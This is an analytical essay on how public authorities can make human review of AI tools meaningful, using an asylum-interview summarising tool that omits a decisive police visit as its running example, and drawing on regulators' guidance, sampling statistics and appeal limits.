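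The Universal Credit trial avoids the most obvious failure in Michigan, because a person examines the claim before the department changes a payment. Its reviewers will still apply the department's guidance to whichever claims the model selects. If that guidance is wrong about how to treat cleaners whose hours change every week, a more accurate model could send more of their claims to officials who will miscalculate their benefit.

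## Designing the official's check of a single case

Michigan's investigators confirmed thousands of false fraud findings, many because the agency's procedure had them work from averaged wages. An authority therefore has to do more than tell officials to check. It has to decide which records they open and in what order, what they write down, and how much time they get.

### Advice from two regulators

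*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common assumptions about oversight as too optimistic. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. One assumption is that a tool will pass unusual cases to a person. Many tools cannot detect cases they are unable to handle, so a designer has to build in the handover. Another is that an official can judge an output without being influenced by it. Authorities also tend to assume that officials know when to intervene, have the power and means to do so, and will find explanations helpful.

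The EDPS particularly criticises the idea that officials can make up for a poor tool. It cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. The system's makers relied on doctors to catch unsuitable recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from March, is more practical. It contains many questions for whoever designs the check, such as how many cases an official assesses in a day and whether she can correct the data. The final guidelines came out in July. According to a government summary, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), they also consist of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

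In August the Dutch Data Protection Authority applied the final guidelines to the Dutch tax administration, which has more than 100 programs for selecting cases that need attention. The tax administration said that people intervened in the results of more than three quarters of them. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. For it to be meaningful, the official needs all the relevant data, including anything the taxpayer can add, and a general understanding of how the program reaches its results. She must also be able to overrule the program, and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders her, the decision may still count as solely automated.

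### Links from the summary to the transcript

The summaries in the UK pilot had no page references. With a link, an official who doubted the sentence about Mrs K.'s passport could find its source in seconds. The official should then read the whole answer and the question before it, because a model can attach a real page number to a statement that the page does not support. Most of the work falls to the developer, who has to build the links and test how often they lead to the right passage.

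The EDPS cites research on explanations, a related kind of help. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose correctly less often when a program recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easy-to-follow explanation. Linked page numbers might similarly reassure an official who never clicks on them. But the links at least lead to evidence she can test, which an explanation may not.

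Links cannot help the official find omissions, such as the visit to the mother's flat. A program could shade every page that the summary does not cite, to show the official what the summary left out. But if a three-sentence summary of a 50-page file cites three pages, the program will shade the other 47.

### Reading the evidence first

In its draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns of anchoring, for example when a program labels someone a "potential fraudster" before the official has read the file. The simplest remedy is to hide the output from the official until she has read the evidence.

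The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with a rating suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. Some hospitals therefore encourage clinicians to make their own judgment before they see the system's. Looking at an image first takes a radiologist little time, but an asylum official who reads the transcript first loses most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

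The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, is less strict about whether the reviewer sees the evidence before the tool's output. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiter who goes through a tool's scores together with the candidates' answers and can also consult their CVs. The ICO considers this involvement meaningful, although the recruiter may have seen the scores before the evidence.

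An official who reads the case first can also write down her view before she opens the output, so that the record will show if she changes her mind whenever the tool disagrees. The Dutch draft suggests this as an occasional test, in which the official makes several decisions before the algorithm does and someone compares the two sets. It calls this "cognitive forcing" but cites no experiment in support. The EDPS recommends the same step for non-urgent work because it makes automation bias easier to detect.

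A summary makes no recommendation for the official to compare with her own, so her first view should consist mainly of facts and questions she still has to answer, such as "why did the police go to the flat?" This also reduces the risk that she will become attached to her first view. If she has written "probably refuse", she may defend that view against good evidence.

### Looking for what is missing

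Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation*, review is complete when a responsible person confirms that an output is factually correct, appropriate for use and something they are willing to stand behind. The three sentences about Mrs K. are factually correct, and a conscientious official might well stand behind them because the official would not know that anything was missing.

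An official can find false statements in a summary by checking each statement against the transcript, but to find omissions she has to read the whole transcript. She lists the relevant facts as she reads, then crosses off those that the summary includes. Any facts left on her list are omissions.

Fox and colleagues cite a study of physicians that suggests people can do this in at least one other field. Their own tests suggest that a second language model would be a poor substitute for a person.

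A list of standard questions takes less time. If one of the questions is whether the police have approached any relatives, the official has a reason to look for page 41. But somebody has to think of each question beforehand, so a list is least likely to cover the most unusual facts.

### Writing the reasons and disagreeing with the tool

Idaho's *OAH AI Guidelines* (2025) forbid administrative law judges at the state's hearings office to use AI at any stage of drafting a decision, even for an outline. An outline can anchor an official just as a summary can. If an AI-generated outline for Mrs K.'s decision had headings for her husband's arrest, her politics and her passport, the official would have no obvious place to discuss the visit to her mother's flat.

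An official who writes her own reasons has to look for evidence to support each finding, while one who edits a finished draft may only correct its wording. However, the official writing her own reasons could still paraphrase the summary without opening the transcript, so the authority should ask for a page number beside each finding. Writing reasons will also take her longer. It is plausible that this approach improves decisions, but a rule like Idaho's is not evidence that it does.

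She must also feel free to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the result. But their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that advisers rarely overrode the program.

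The Dutch draft concludes that an authority should let officials overrule an algorithm without punishing them for a mistake, but should still check the quality of their work. The authority could do this by asking for a short reason in every case, whether the official follows the output or departs from it. The ICO's *Human review* likewise recommends logging what reviewers considered as well as what they overrode. Writing a reason adds a minute or two to every case, and some officials will paste in a stock phrase.

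The Polish case is good evidence that fear of scrutiny discourages corrections. Removing this fear would not necessarily lead officials to correct the right outputs, and it could also increase false overrides.

### Practising on known errors

General warnings about automation bias may do little to help officials who use summaries, since training did not reduce omission errors in flight-simulator research by Skitka and colleagues. The EDPS recommends showing officials examples of the tool's actual failures, and cites research in which people who encountered failures during training showed less automation bias.

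Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A trainer could test officials in a similar way, using old interviews, by deleting one decisive fact from each summary and revealing it afterwards. The officials would need the transcript and enough time to read it because the deleted fact, unlike a threat in an X-ray image, does not appear in the summary they are checking.

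The ICO and the Dutch authority also suggest mystery shopping, their term for slipping deliberately misleading outputs into officials' work. In asylum work, someone would have to make sure that no real decision rested on such an output. The Dutch draft adds that officials should regularly decide a case without the algorithm. This gives up the time the algorithm would have saved on that case, but it maintains the skills officials need for checking.

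### The procedure on Mrs K.'s file

Suppose that the official did not interview Mrs K. herself. She reads the form and the medical letter first, which takes the same time with or without the tool, and then follows these steps:

| Step | What she opens | What she records | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The transcript, all 50 pages | Each relevant fact, with its page number | 72 |
| 2 | Nothing new | A first view and the questions still open | 4 |
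| 3 | The summary and the passages it links to | Whether each passage supports its statement | 3 |
| 4 | The summary beside her own list | Facts missing from either | 5 |
| 5 | Her first view | Her final view, and why it changed or stayed the same | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **87** |

The 72 minutes are the time that the Home Office's figures imply for officials without the tool. The other times are invented.

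In step 1 the official reaches page 41 after about an hour and writes, "Police at mother's flat in March, asked for Mrs K. by name. Supports claim." She notices that the interviewer never established whether Mrs K. had left the country before the visit. If she had, her departure on her own passport is weak evidence of whether the police want her now.

She is therefore undecided at first. She lists three questions for Mrs K.: when she left, which police unit came, and whether her mother could write a statement.

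She then opens the summary. All three statements match their passages, so she finds no errors in step 3. In step 4 she sees that the visit is on her list but not in the summary, and reports the omission to the team that runs the tool. If the summary had contained a fact not on her list, she would have gone back to that page, because the mistake might have been hers.

She writes in her final record that the file does not yet support a decision and that Mrs K. needs a second interview. The table leaves out the time for that interview, which would have been needed even with a faster reader or a better summary.

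### How the check compares with the time saved

The full check takes 87 minutes, which is 15 minutes longer than working without the tool, so it cancels out the 23 minutes that the tool saved in the pilot. The pilot's users needed about 49 minutes, 38 fewer than the full check takes.

Savings seem modest at Dutch Customs, as they are at the Home Office. TNO (2026), a Dutch research organisation, found that automating particular tasks at Dutch Customs, such as writing and searching for information, seemed to bring mainly small gains. A few minutes of checking could cancel out gains of that size.

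Suppose managers set a target of five claims a week and allow 49 minutes for each transcript. An official who does the full check will need another 38 minutes per claim, or 190 minutes a week. If managers do not give her that time, she will have to skip steps or miss her target. The EDPS blames such targets for part of the harm in Robodebt. By its account, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because managers valued volume over accuracy. It also cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse.

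The Dutch draft suggests going through the process several times with the officials who do the work, on synthetic data if necessary, to see how long they take. It does not prescribe a number of minutes, because the right time depends on the decision. An authority could run these trials before it sets a target. It would then probably decide fewer cases per official, and applicants would wait longer unless it hired more staff.

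### Whether a shorter check is enough

A manager could reasonably object that a summarising tool is not worth buying if officials must read everything anyway. One answer is to treat the tool as a second reader. If the official had missed page 41 and the summary had included it, the tool would have prevented the error. The authority would be spending 15 minutes per case on greater thoroughness, which may be worthwhile, but ministers have usually promised speed.

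Supporters of the tool reply that an official could check only the facts that decide the case, because most of a transcript, such as the name of Mrs K.'s school, does not affect the outcome. Suppose the summary marks three decisive facts and links each to two pages of transcript. The official would read those six pages in about nine minutes if she took 86 seconds a page, as officials without the tool do. She would almost certainly find out if the sentence about the passport were false.

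This is a good way to catch false statements about the most important facts. But in Mrs K.'s case the tool would have chosen the arrest, her politics and the passport. The official would confirm that all three statements were true, and might then refuse the claim with more confidence than if she had checked nothing. The log would record that the official had opened every link. The tool's error in ranking page 41 too low would have affected both the summary and the check.

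The official can avoid some of this by choosing her questions before she opens the output. In an asylum claim, an obvious question is whether the authorities have ever looked for the applicant. She could search the transcript for "police" and read every page where the word appears, which would include page 41. If there were 14 such pages, she would need about 20 minutes. With the other 15 minutes of the procedure, the check would take about 35 minutes, roughly half the time of a full reading. But if the interpreter had said that "some men" came to the flat, the search would have missed that passage.

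Another possibility is to require the full check only before a refusal. This suits the problem quite well, because an omission that hurts the applicant makes her claim look weaker and so makes a full check more likely. If half of all claims needed the full check and the rest took 49 minutes, the average would be

(87 + 49) / 2 = 68 minutes,

which is still four minutes less than without the tool. The authority would examine favourable cases less closely, so it would have to accept a greater risk of granting asylum to someone whose summary left out a damaging fact.

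The official would also have to look at the summary first to see the likely outcome, and the summary could then anchor her reading of the transcript. To avoid this, she could pass likely refusals to a colleague who has not seen the summary. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement in which two people assess a case without knowing each other's view. The handover has a drawback if the first official conducted the interview, since she may remember things that the transcript does not convey. Mrs K.'s case would still go to the colleague because the summary of her interview suggests refusal. The colleague would start with the transcript and reach page 41 in about an hour.

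## Checking the whole system and letting the affected person correct it

Mrs K.'s file would now be correct, but the tool would probably keep omitting police visits to relatives from other people's summaries. Officials would have to find each omission separately. If the authority discovered the pattern, the developer might be able to correct it for everyone.

The main argument for securing accuracy across the whole system is that one change to a tool can prevent errors in many cases. Suppose a tool writes 20,000 summaries a year and omits a decisive fact from 800 of them. Checking every summary in full would add about 12,700 hours a year, at 38 minutes more per case than officials seem to have needed in the Home Office pilot. If tests showed that 600 of the omissions concerned relatives, one change to the tool might prevent most of those without taking any of the officials' time.

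*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) bases a proposal for US law on a similar idea. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. An agency would need a new legal procedure for any update that in effect amended the rule a system applies. Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because an agency can often reuse one evaluation for many of them.

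However, an audit gives only a rate for the whole system. A judge who learned that 96 per cent of summaries were complete would still not know whether Mrs K.'s was. The duty of careful examination applies to her case, so a good audit alone could not satisfy it, although it could help an authority decide how much its officials need to check.

### Justifying a tool before anyone uses it

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a high-stakes tool in writing and get public approval for it before any official uses it. He does not want to ban algorithms or remove officials from decisions.

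The agency must first justify using the tool in the decision. Green would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the tool. Trust requires rigorous tests on the actual task, access to the code and training data, and a higher standard of proof when mistakes do more harm.

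| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding asylum claims takes a lot of discretion. Under this scheme, a summarising tool that failed 45 of 203 checks by Home Office specialists would probably be unsuitable for this work. A much better tool would still need evidence that officials examine claims better with it than without it.

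The agency must then show that people can do the oversight it expects of them. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public to find out where people and the tool work badly together, followed by experiments with the officials who will use it. To test a summarising tool, one group of officials could read old interviews with summaries and another could read them without, and the agency could compare how many relevant facts each group found. The Home Office's pilots were somewhat similar, but officials saw only summaries that specialists had approved.

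Norris told Parliament on 28 April 2026, a day after the summary tool went live, that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. Green's proposal would require a monitoring plan before launch.

Green's model for public approval is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must publish a report on the uses, impacts and governance of any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal.

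Someone who thinks officials already examine claims badly could object that months of testing would prolong a poor system. Green answers that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform itself in other ways. His reliance on elected bodies is harder to defend in asylum cases, because asylum seekers usually cannot vote and a council or parliament might approve a tool that works badly for them. Its approval would be useful, but the tool would still need good test results.

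### Who should take part, and when

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for two advocacy organisations, addresses the same problem in US public benefits. It recommends involving people from the moment an agency first considers a tool until it stops using it. That includes when the agency writes its request to suppliers, which is often the last chance to ask for something like page references at little cost.

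Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to involve claimants and their advocates, the staff who use the tool, and its developers. Claimants can spot errors that officials cannot. If a program matches a woman to a stranger's record, she will know that the record is not hers, while an official sees only a plausible match. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would give claimants formal powers to obtain information from agencies and contractors, and would pay them for their time. They doubt that a standard 30-day comment period is long enough for the public to assess a system that took years to develop.

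They also explain when someone other than the caseworker should handle a problem. In their example, a tool regularly underestimates the hours of home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could raise the hours one person at a time, but some would forget or run out of time, so staff with more authority should correct the tool.

Their report draws on a workshop and existing research, and they acknowledge that the research does not establish which oversight techniques work in benefits. They also expect the cost of oversight to offset some of the hoped-for savings. An agency should therefore treat their recommendations as sensible ideas to test.

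### Sampling the tool's output

A dip sample is the simplest way to find out how often a tool fails. If the Home Office's specialists drew their 203 summaries at random, the best estimate of the failure rate is 45/203, or 22.2 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies by chance, is

√(0.222 × 0.778 / 203) ≈ 0.029.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 17 to 28 per cent. Even the lower end is well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

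Open Rights Group criticises the department for checking only 0.3 per cent of its summaries, but that percentage hardly affects how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. A random sample of 203 is almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 7,000. The specialists would need to check about four times as many, or 812, to halve the width of the interval. How they chose the summaries matters much more. If they picked ones that already looked doubtful, the interval does not apply to the rest.

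Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) cites a UK government testing framework in which, as an illustrative threshold, reviewers must find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. In the Home Office's sample 78 per cent passed, but the interval of roughly 72 to 83 per cent includes the threshold, so it is unclear whether the tool meets it. Even a tool that met the threshold could produce a faulty summary for nearly one applicant in five, which seems far too many when a mistake could return someone to persecution.

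A random sample can easily miss a small group. If 1 per cent of applicants speak a particular language, a sample of 200 will contain two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent.

Suppose the tool fails for 60 per cent of these applicants and 20 per cent of everyone else. The overall failure rate is then 20.4 per cent, so nobody would notice the problem from the average. The authority could instead draw 100 summaries from that language group and weight the results to match the group's share of all cases. Yorke similarly drew 60 items from most topics in her experiment, including rare ones, and weighted them afterwards.

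The specialists also have to read the transcripts, or they will miss what the summaries leave out. Reading 203 transcripts at 72 minutes each would take about 244 hours, less than seven weeks' work for one person. Two specialists should review some of the summaries separately, because the Home Office's reviewers have disagreed widely about quality before.

### Inserting known errors

The sample only shows how often the tool fails. To measure how often officials notice these failures, the authority needs summaries with faults it already knows about.

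The authority could take 100 closed cases, delete a decisive fact from 50 of the summaries and leave the other 50 complete. Officials would then work through all 100 in the time they normally have, without knowing which summaries were faulty. If they found 20 of the 50 omissions, their catch rate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 26 to 54 per cent. The complete summaries would show how often officials changed something that was right. The authority could put both results into the residual-error formula. With a failure rate of 22 per cent and a catch rate of 40 per cent, about 13 per cent of summaries would still have uncorrected faults, before counting any mistakes the officials added.

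The test could easily overstate how well officials catch errors, because half of its summaries are faulty and people check more carefully when they keep finding errors. A more realistic test would make one summary in 20 faulty, but the authority would then need 1,000 summaries to test 50 omissions and might have to spread the test over several months.

The deleted facts should also resemble the tool's real omissions. Officials would probably notice if Mrs K.'s summary left out her husband's arrest, so deleting the arrest would reveal little about whether they would notice the omission of an answer on page 41. The specialists' sample can provide realistic examples, which is another reason to record what was wrong with each failed summary.

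### Override rates and review times

Counting overrides takes managers much less work, because the computer system may already record them. The table uses invented figures for four offices with 1,000 cases each. The tool recommends a decision in every case.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 18 | 10 | 180 | 40 |
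| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 2 | 10 | 20 | 160 |
| **Overrides** | **20 (2%)** | **20 (2%)** | **200 (20%)** | **200 (20%)** |
| Errors left | 4 | 200 | 40 | 220 |

Reviewers cannot judge an office's oversight from its override rate alone. Offices A and B both override 2 per cent of outputs, but officials in A have an accurate tool and catch nearly all its errors, while those in B let 190 errors through. Offices C and D both override 20 per cent, but officials in C correct many of a poor tool's errors, while those in D more than double the number of errors. Reviewers would have to check a sample of cases against the evidence to tell A from B, or C from D.

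A change in the override rate may be more informative than the rate itself. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop, because the developer may have improved the tool or a manager may have raised the officials' targets. Green also wants agencies to compare overrides by race, since officials might correct the tool more readily for some groups than for others.

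Review times have a similar weakness, because a long time does not prove that an official checked carefully. A short time can still reveal a poor check. If the log shows that she had a 50-page transcript open for four minutes, she did not read it. But if it was open for 72 minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else. If managers start rewarding long times, officials will soon learn to leave transcripts open without reading them.

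An official can ignore a summary without changing it, so there may be no override to count. The authority would have to give officials a quick way to report omissions, then compare the number of reports with the number expected from its specialists' sample. In an office that handles 1,000 summaries with a 22 per cent failure rate, three reports would suggest that officials are not noticing faults or not reporting them.

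### Sending uncertain cases to officials

An authority that cannot check everything may send officials only the outputs that seem uncertain. Yorke's experiment gives a reason for caution about this. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that MPs asked the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight set-ups, which differed in ways such as whether the instructions included examples. Each set-up matched the human coders on 68 to 70 per cent of the questions, but 24 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

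She then applied the same review rule to all eight, which flagged an output for human review if the model's score, a probability taken from one point in its answer, was below 0.99. The rule flagged 41.0 per cent of outputs in one set-up and 0.9 per cent in another.

With the default set-up, the rule worked moderately well. It flagged 36 per cent of the outputs, about 432, and the unflagged outputs matched the human coders' labels more often than average. But based on her percentages, about 126 of the roughly 365 labels that differed from the human coders' would not have reached a reviewer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only about 11 outputs and missed about 370 labels that differed.

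The low figure is at least partly a technical effect, because when the reasoning comes first, the score may come from a point before the final answer and so carry little information about it. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. However, it shows that a sensible change to the instructions can break a review rule without changing the tool's overall accuracy, so an authority should retest the rule after every such change.

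The experiment covers one model and one task, and sorting questions into topics is much easier to score than summarising an interview. Some of the human labels were debatable. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the flagged labels they would have corrected.

Yorke also found that leaving out cases can make a tool look more accurate without improving it. When she kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although none of its labels had changed. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which cases it left out of its tests. Testing and oversight were standard expectations in the 37 UK and EU policy documents Yorke reviewed, but the documents did not consistently require organisations to report effects like these.

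An uncertainty score is unlikely to help Mrs K., because all three sentences in her summary are true and there is no obvious reason for the model to score them as uncertain. Her authority would do better to choose cases for checking by their features, such as a likely refusal, a mention of torture or a rare language. It should also send officials a random share of the cases that this rule would let through, perhaps 5 per cent, to find out what the rule misses.

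### Telling applicants and showing them the summary

Mrs K. was at the interview and may remember telling the official about the police visit. She could read the three translated sentences in a minute and might notice that the visit is missing, while an official would need more than an hour with the transcript. Her memory is also independent of the tool and the official, so she may catch errors that both would miss.

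The Home Office still does not give applicants this opportunity. Illingworth notes that applicants are allowed to correct the interview record but never see the summary. Alsherif and Deen add that neither asylum tool appears in the government's public repository of algorithmic tools and that the department has refused to disclose the summary tool's prompt. The department also confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

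Telling Mrs K. that AI was used to summarise her interview would achieve little by itself, because she still would not know that anything was missing. But it would alert her to the summary, which she is unlikely to request if she does not know it exists. The summary is personal data about her, so data protection law gives her a right to request a copy, subject to exemptions that include one for immigration control in the UK.

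It would be simpler to send every applicant the summary before the decision, with a week or two to respond. The official could check each correction against the transcript, so an applicant could not easily change her story. The official would treat anything she added that was not in the transcript as new evidence and could ask her about it.

Some applicants would still miss important omissions. Mrs K. mentioned the police visit while talking about her mother's health and may not realise that it matters legally. Others cannot read well, have no lawyer, or find it painful to go through an account of torture again. An authority should not assume that a summary is complete just because the applicant did not object. The procedure would add a little time to each case, although much less than an appeal would.

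### Explanations and reasons

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

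The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation from the company of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that some information was a trade secret, it had to show that information to the authority or court, which would balance the competing rights.

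This standard is useful for scores. If a claimant learned that her risk score would have been low had the record listed 20 hours of work instead of 10, she could check her payslips and correct the record. But the right applies to automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, so it probably does not extend to a summary that an official reads before deciding. It would also be less helpful for a summary, because Mrs K. needs to see what was left out, and an explanation of how language models condense text would not show her that.

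French law covers more decisions because it includes those in which an algorithm only assists an official. An individual decision based on algorithmic processing must state this. On request, the authority must then explain in intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the processing contributed to the decision
- which data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person
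- the operations that the processing carried out.

A parent who had lost a benefit could use this information to find a wrong income figure or a rule that did not fit her case. The French rules suit calculations well, but under them Mrs K. might be told, accurately, that a language model had summarised her interview transcript, without being told about page 41. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, because the authority could not then explain the result.

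The ordinary duty to give reasons could help more with omissions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, concludes that this duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies use AI but leaves several aspects unclear. It also concludes that data protection law and the draft AI Act did not fill the gaps. The final Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

Suppose the official had to list the evidence for each finding, with page numbers. If she wrote, "The police have shown no interest in the claimant (pages 12, 19 and 33)", Mrs K.'s lawyer could point out that the official had missed page 41. The lawyer would have to guess at the omission if the official wrote only, "I have considered all the evidence". Specific reasons make an omission easier to find, but Mrs K. would receive them only after the refusal.

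### The limits of appeals

Appeals are a valuable check because a judge can hear the applicant and overturn the decision, but many people with a good case never reach a hearing. Almost a third of people refused asylum in 2024-25 did not appeal. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that US benefits claimants often have no lawyer, cannot understand the system they are challenging and struggle with formal hearings. They give no figures for how many claimants give up. Someone who has lost a small weekly payment may reasonably decide that a hearing is not worth the trouble.

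Those who do appeal may wait a long time. According to EIN, the immigration tribunal's open caseload has reached 139,000, up 86 per cent in a year. Asylum appeals were taking 72 weeks on average by mid-2026. Mrs K. might have corrected her summary in an afternoon if she had seen it before the decision.

An authority can rely less on appeals if it treats a successful one as evidence that the tool may have made similar errors in other cases. If a judge found that the summary had omitted a visit to a relative, the authority could search its other refusals for similar omissions and reopen those cases without waiting for the applicants to complain. Michigan eventually did something similar when it re-examined its fraud findings, but by then many people had lived with the accusation for years.

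### Tribunals that use AI themselves

Judges may rely on the same kind of tool as officials. Immigration judges may use Copilot to summarise evidence, and Eastern Eye reports that it can also list the disputed issues and put them into a decision template. In a training video, the senior president of tribunals said that judges who use it come to hearings better prepared. That is plausible, especially as they must give decisions within two weeks of the hearing. But if the list of disputed issues leaves out the police visit, the judge may not ask about it.

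The Justice AI Unit, part of the Ministry of Justice, is piloting live transcription in the immigration tribunal. It reports less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions, but neither measures accuracy. In Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"*, the Administrative Justice Council suggests that AI could flag relevant case law and procedural rules for judges in routine, low-risk matters, without replacing their judgment.

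The danger is that the second check will repeat the first error. Yorke's results give some idea of the risk. Each of her set-ups differed from the human coders on about 30 per cent of the questions. If those differences had been independent, all eight set-ups would have differed from the coders on fewer than one of the 1,199 questions for which she had complete results:

0.3⁸ × 1,199 ≈ 0.08.

All eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one. Some of the set-ups' labels may have been defensible, and all eight used the same model. Still, if the official and the judge both use summaries from related models, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

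People can also repeat a tool's mistake without using AI themselves. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that US hearing officers often defer to the system being challenged, or have no other criteria to apply because the system has replaced the old ones.

A tribunal can make its own use of AI easier to challenge. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that Christopher McNall, a tax judge, disclosed in his decision that he had used AI to summarise documents. He said he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate and that the evaluation was entirely his own. The parties therefore learned about the summaries only once he had ruled. If a tribunal sent its summary to both sides before the hearing, they could point out omissions in time for the judge to consider them.

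At a hearing, Mrs K. can also speak directly to the judge, which she could not do when the official read her file. But she may think she has already told the authorities about the policemen at her mother's flat. If nobody has shown her the summaries, she has no particular reason to mention the policemen again.
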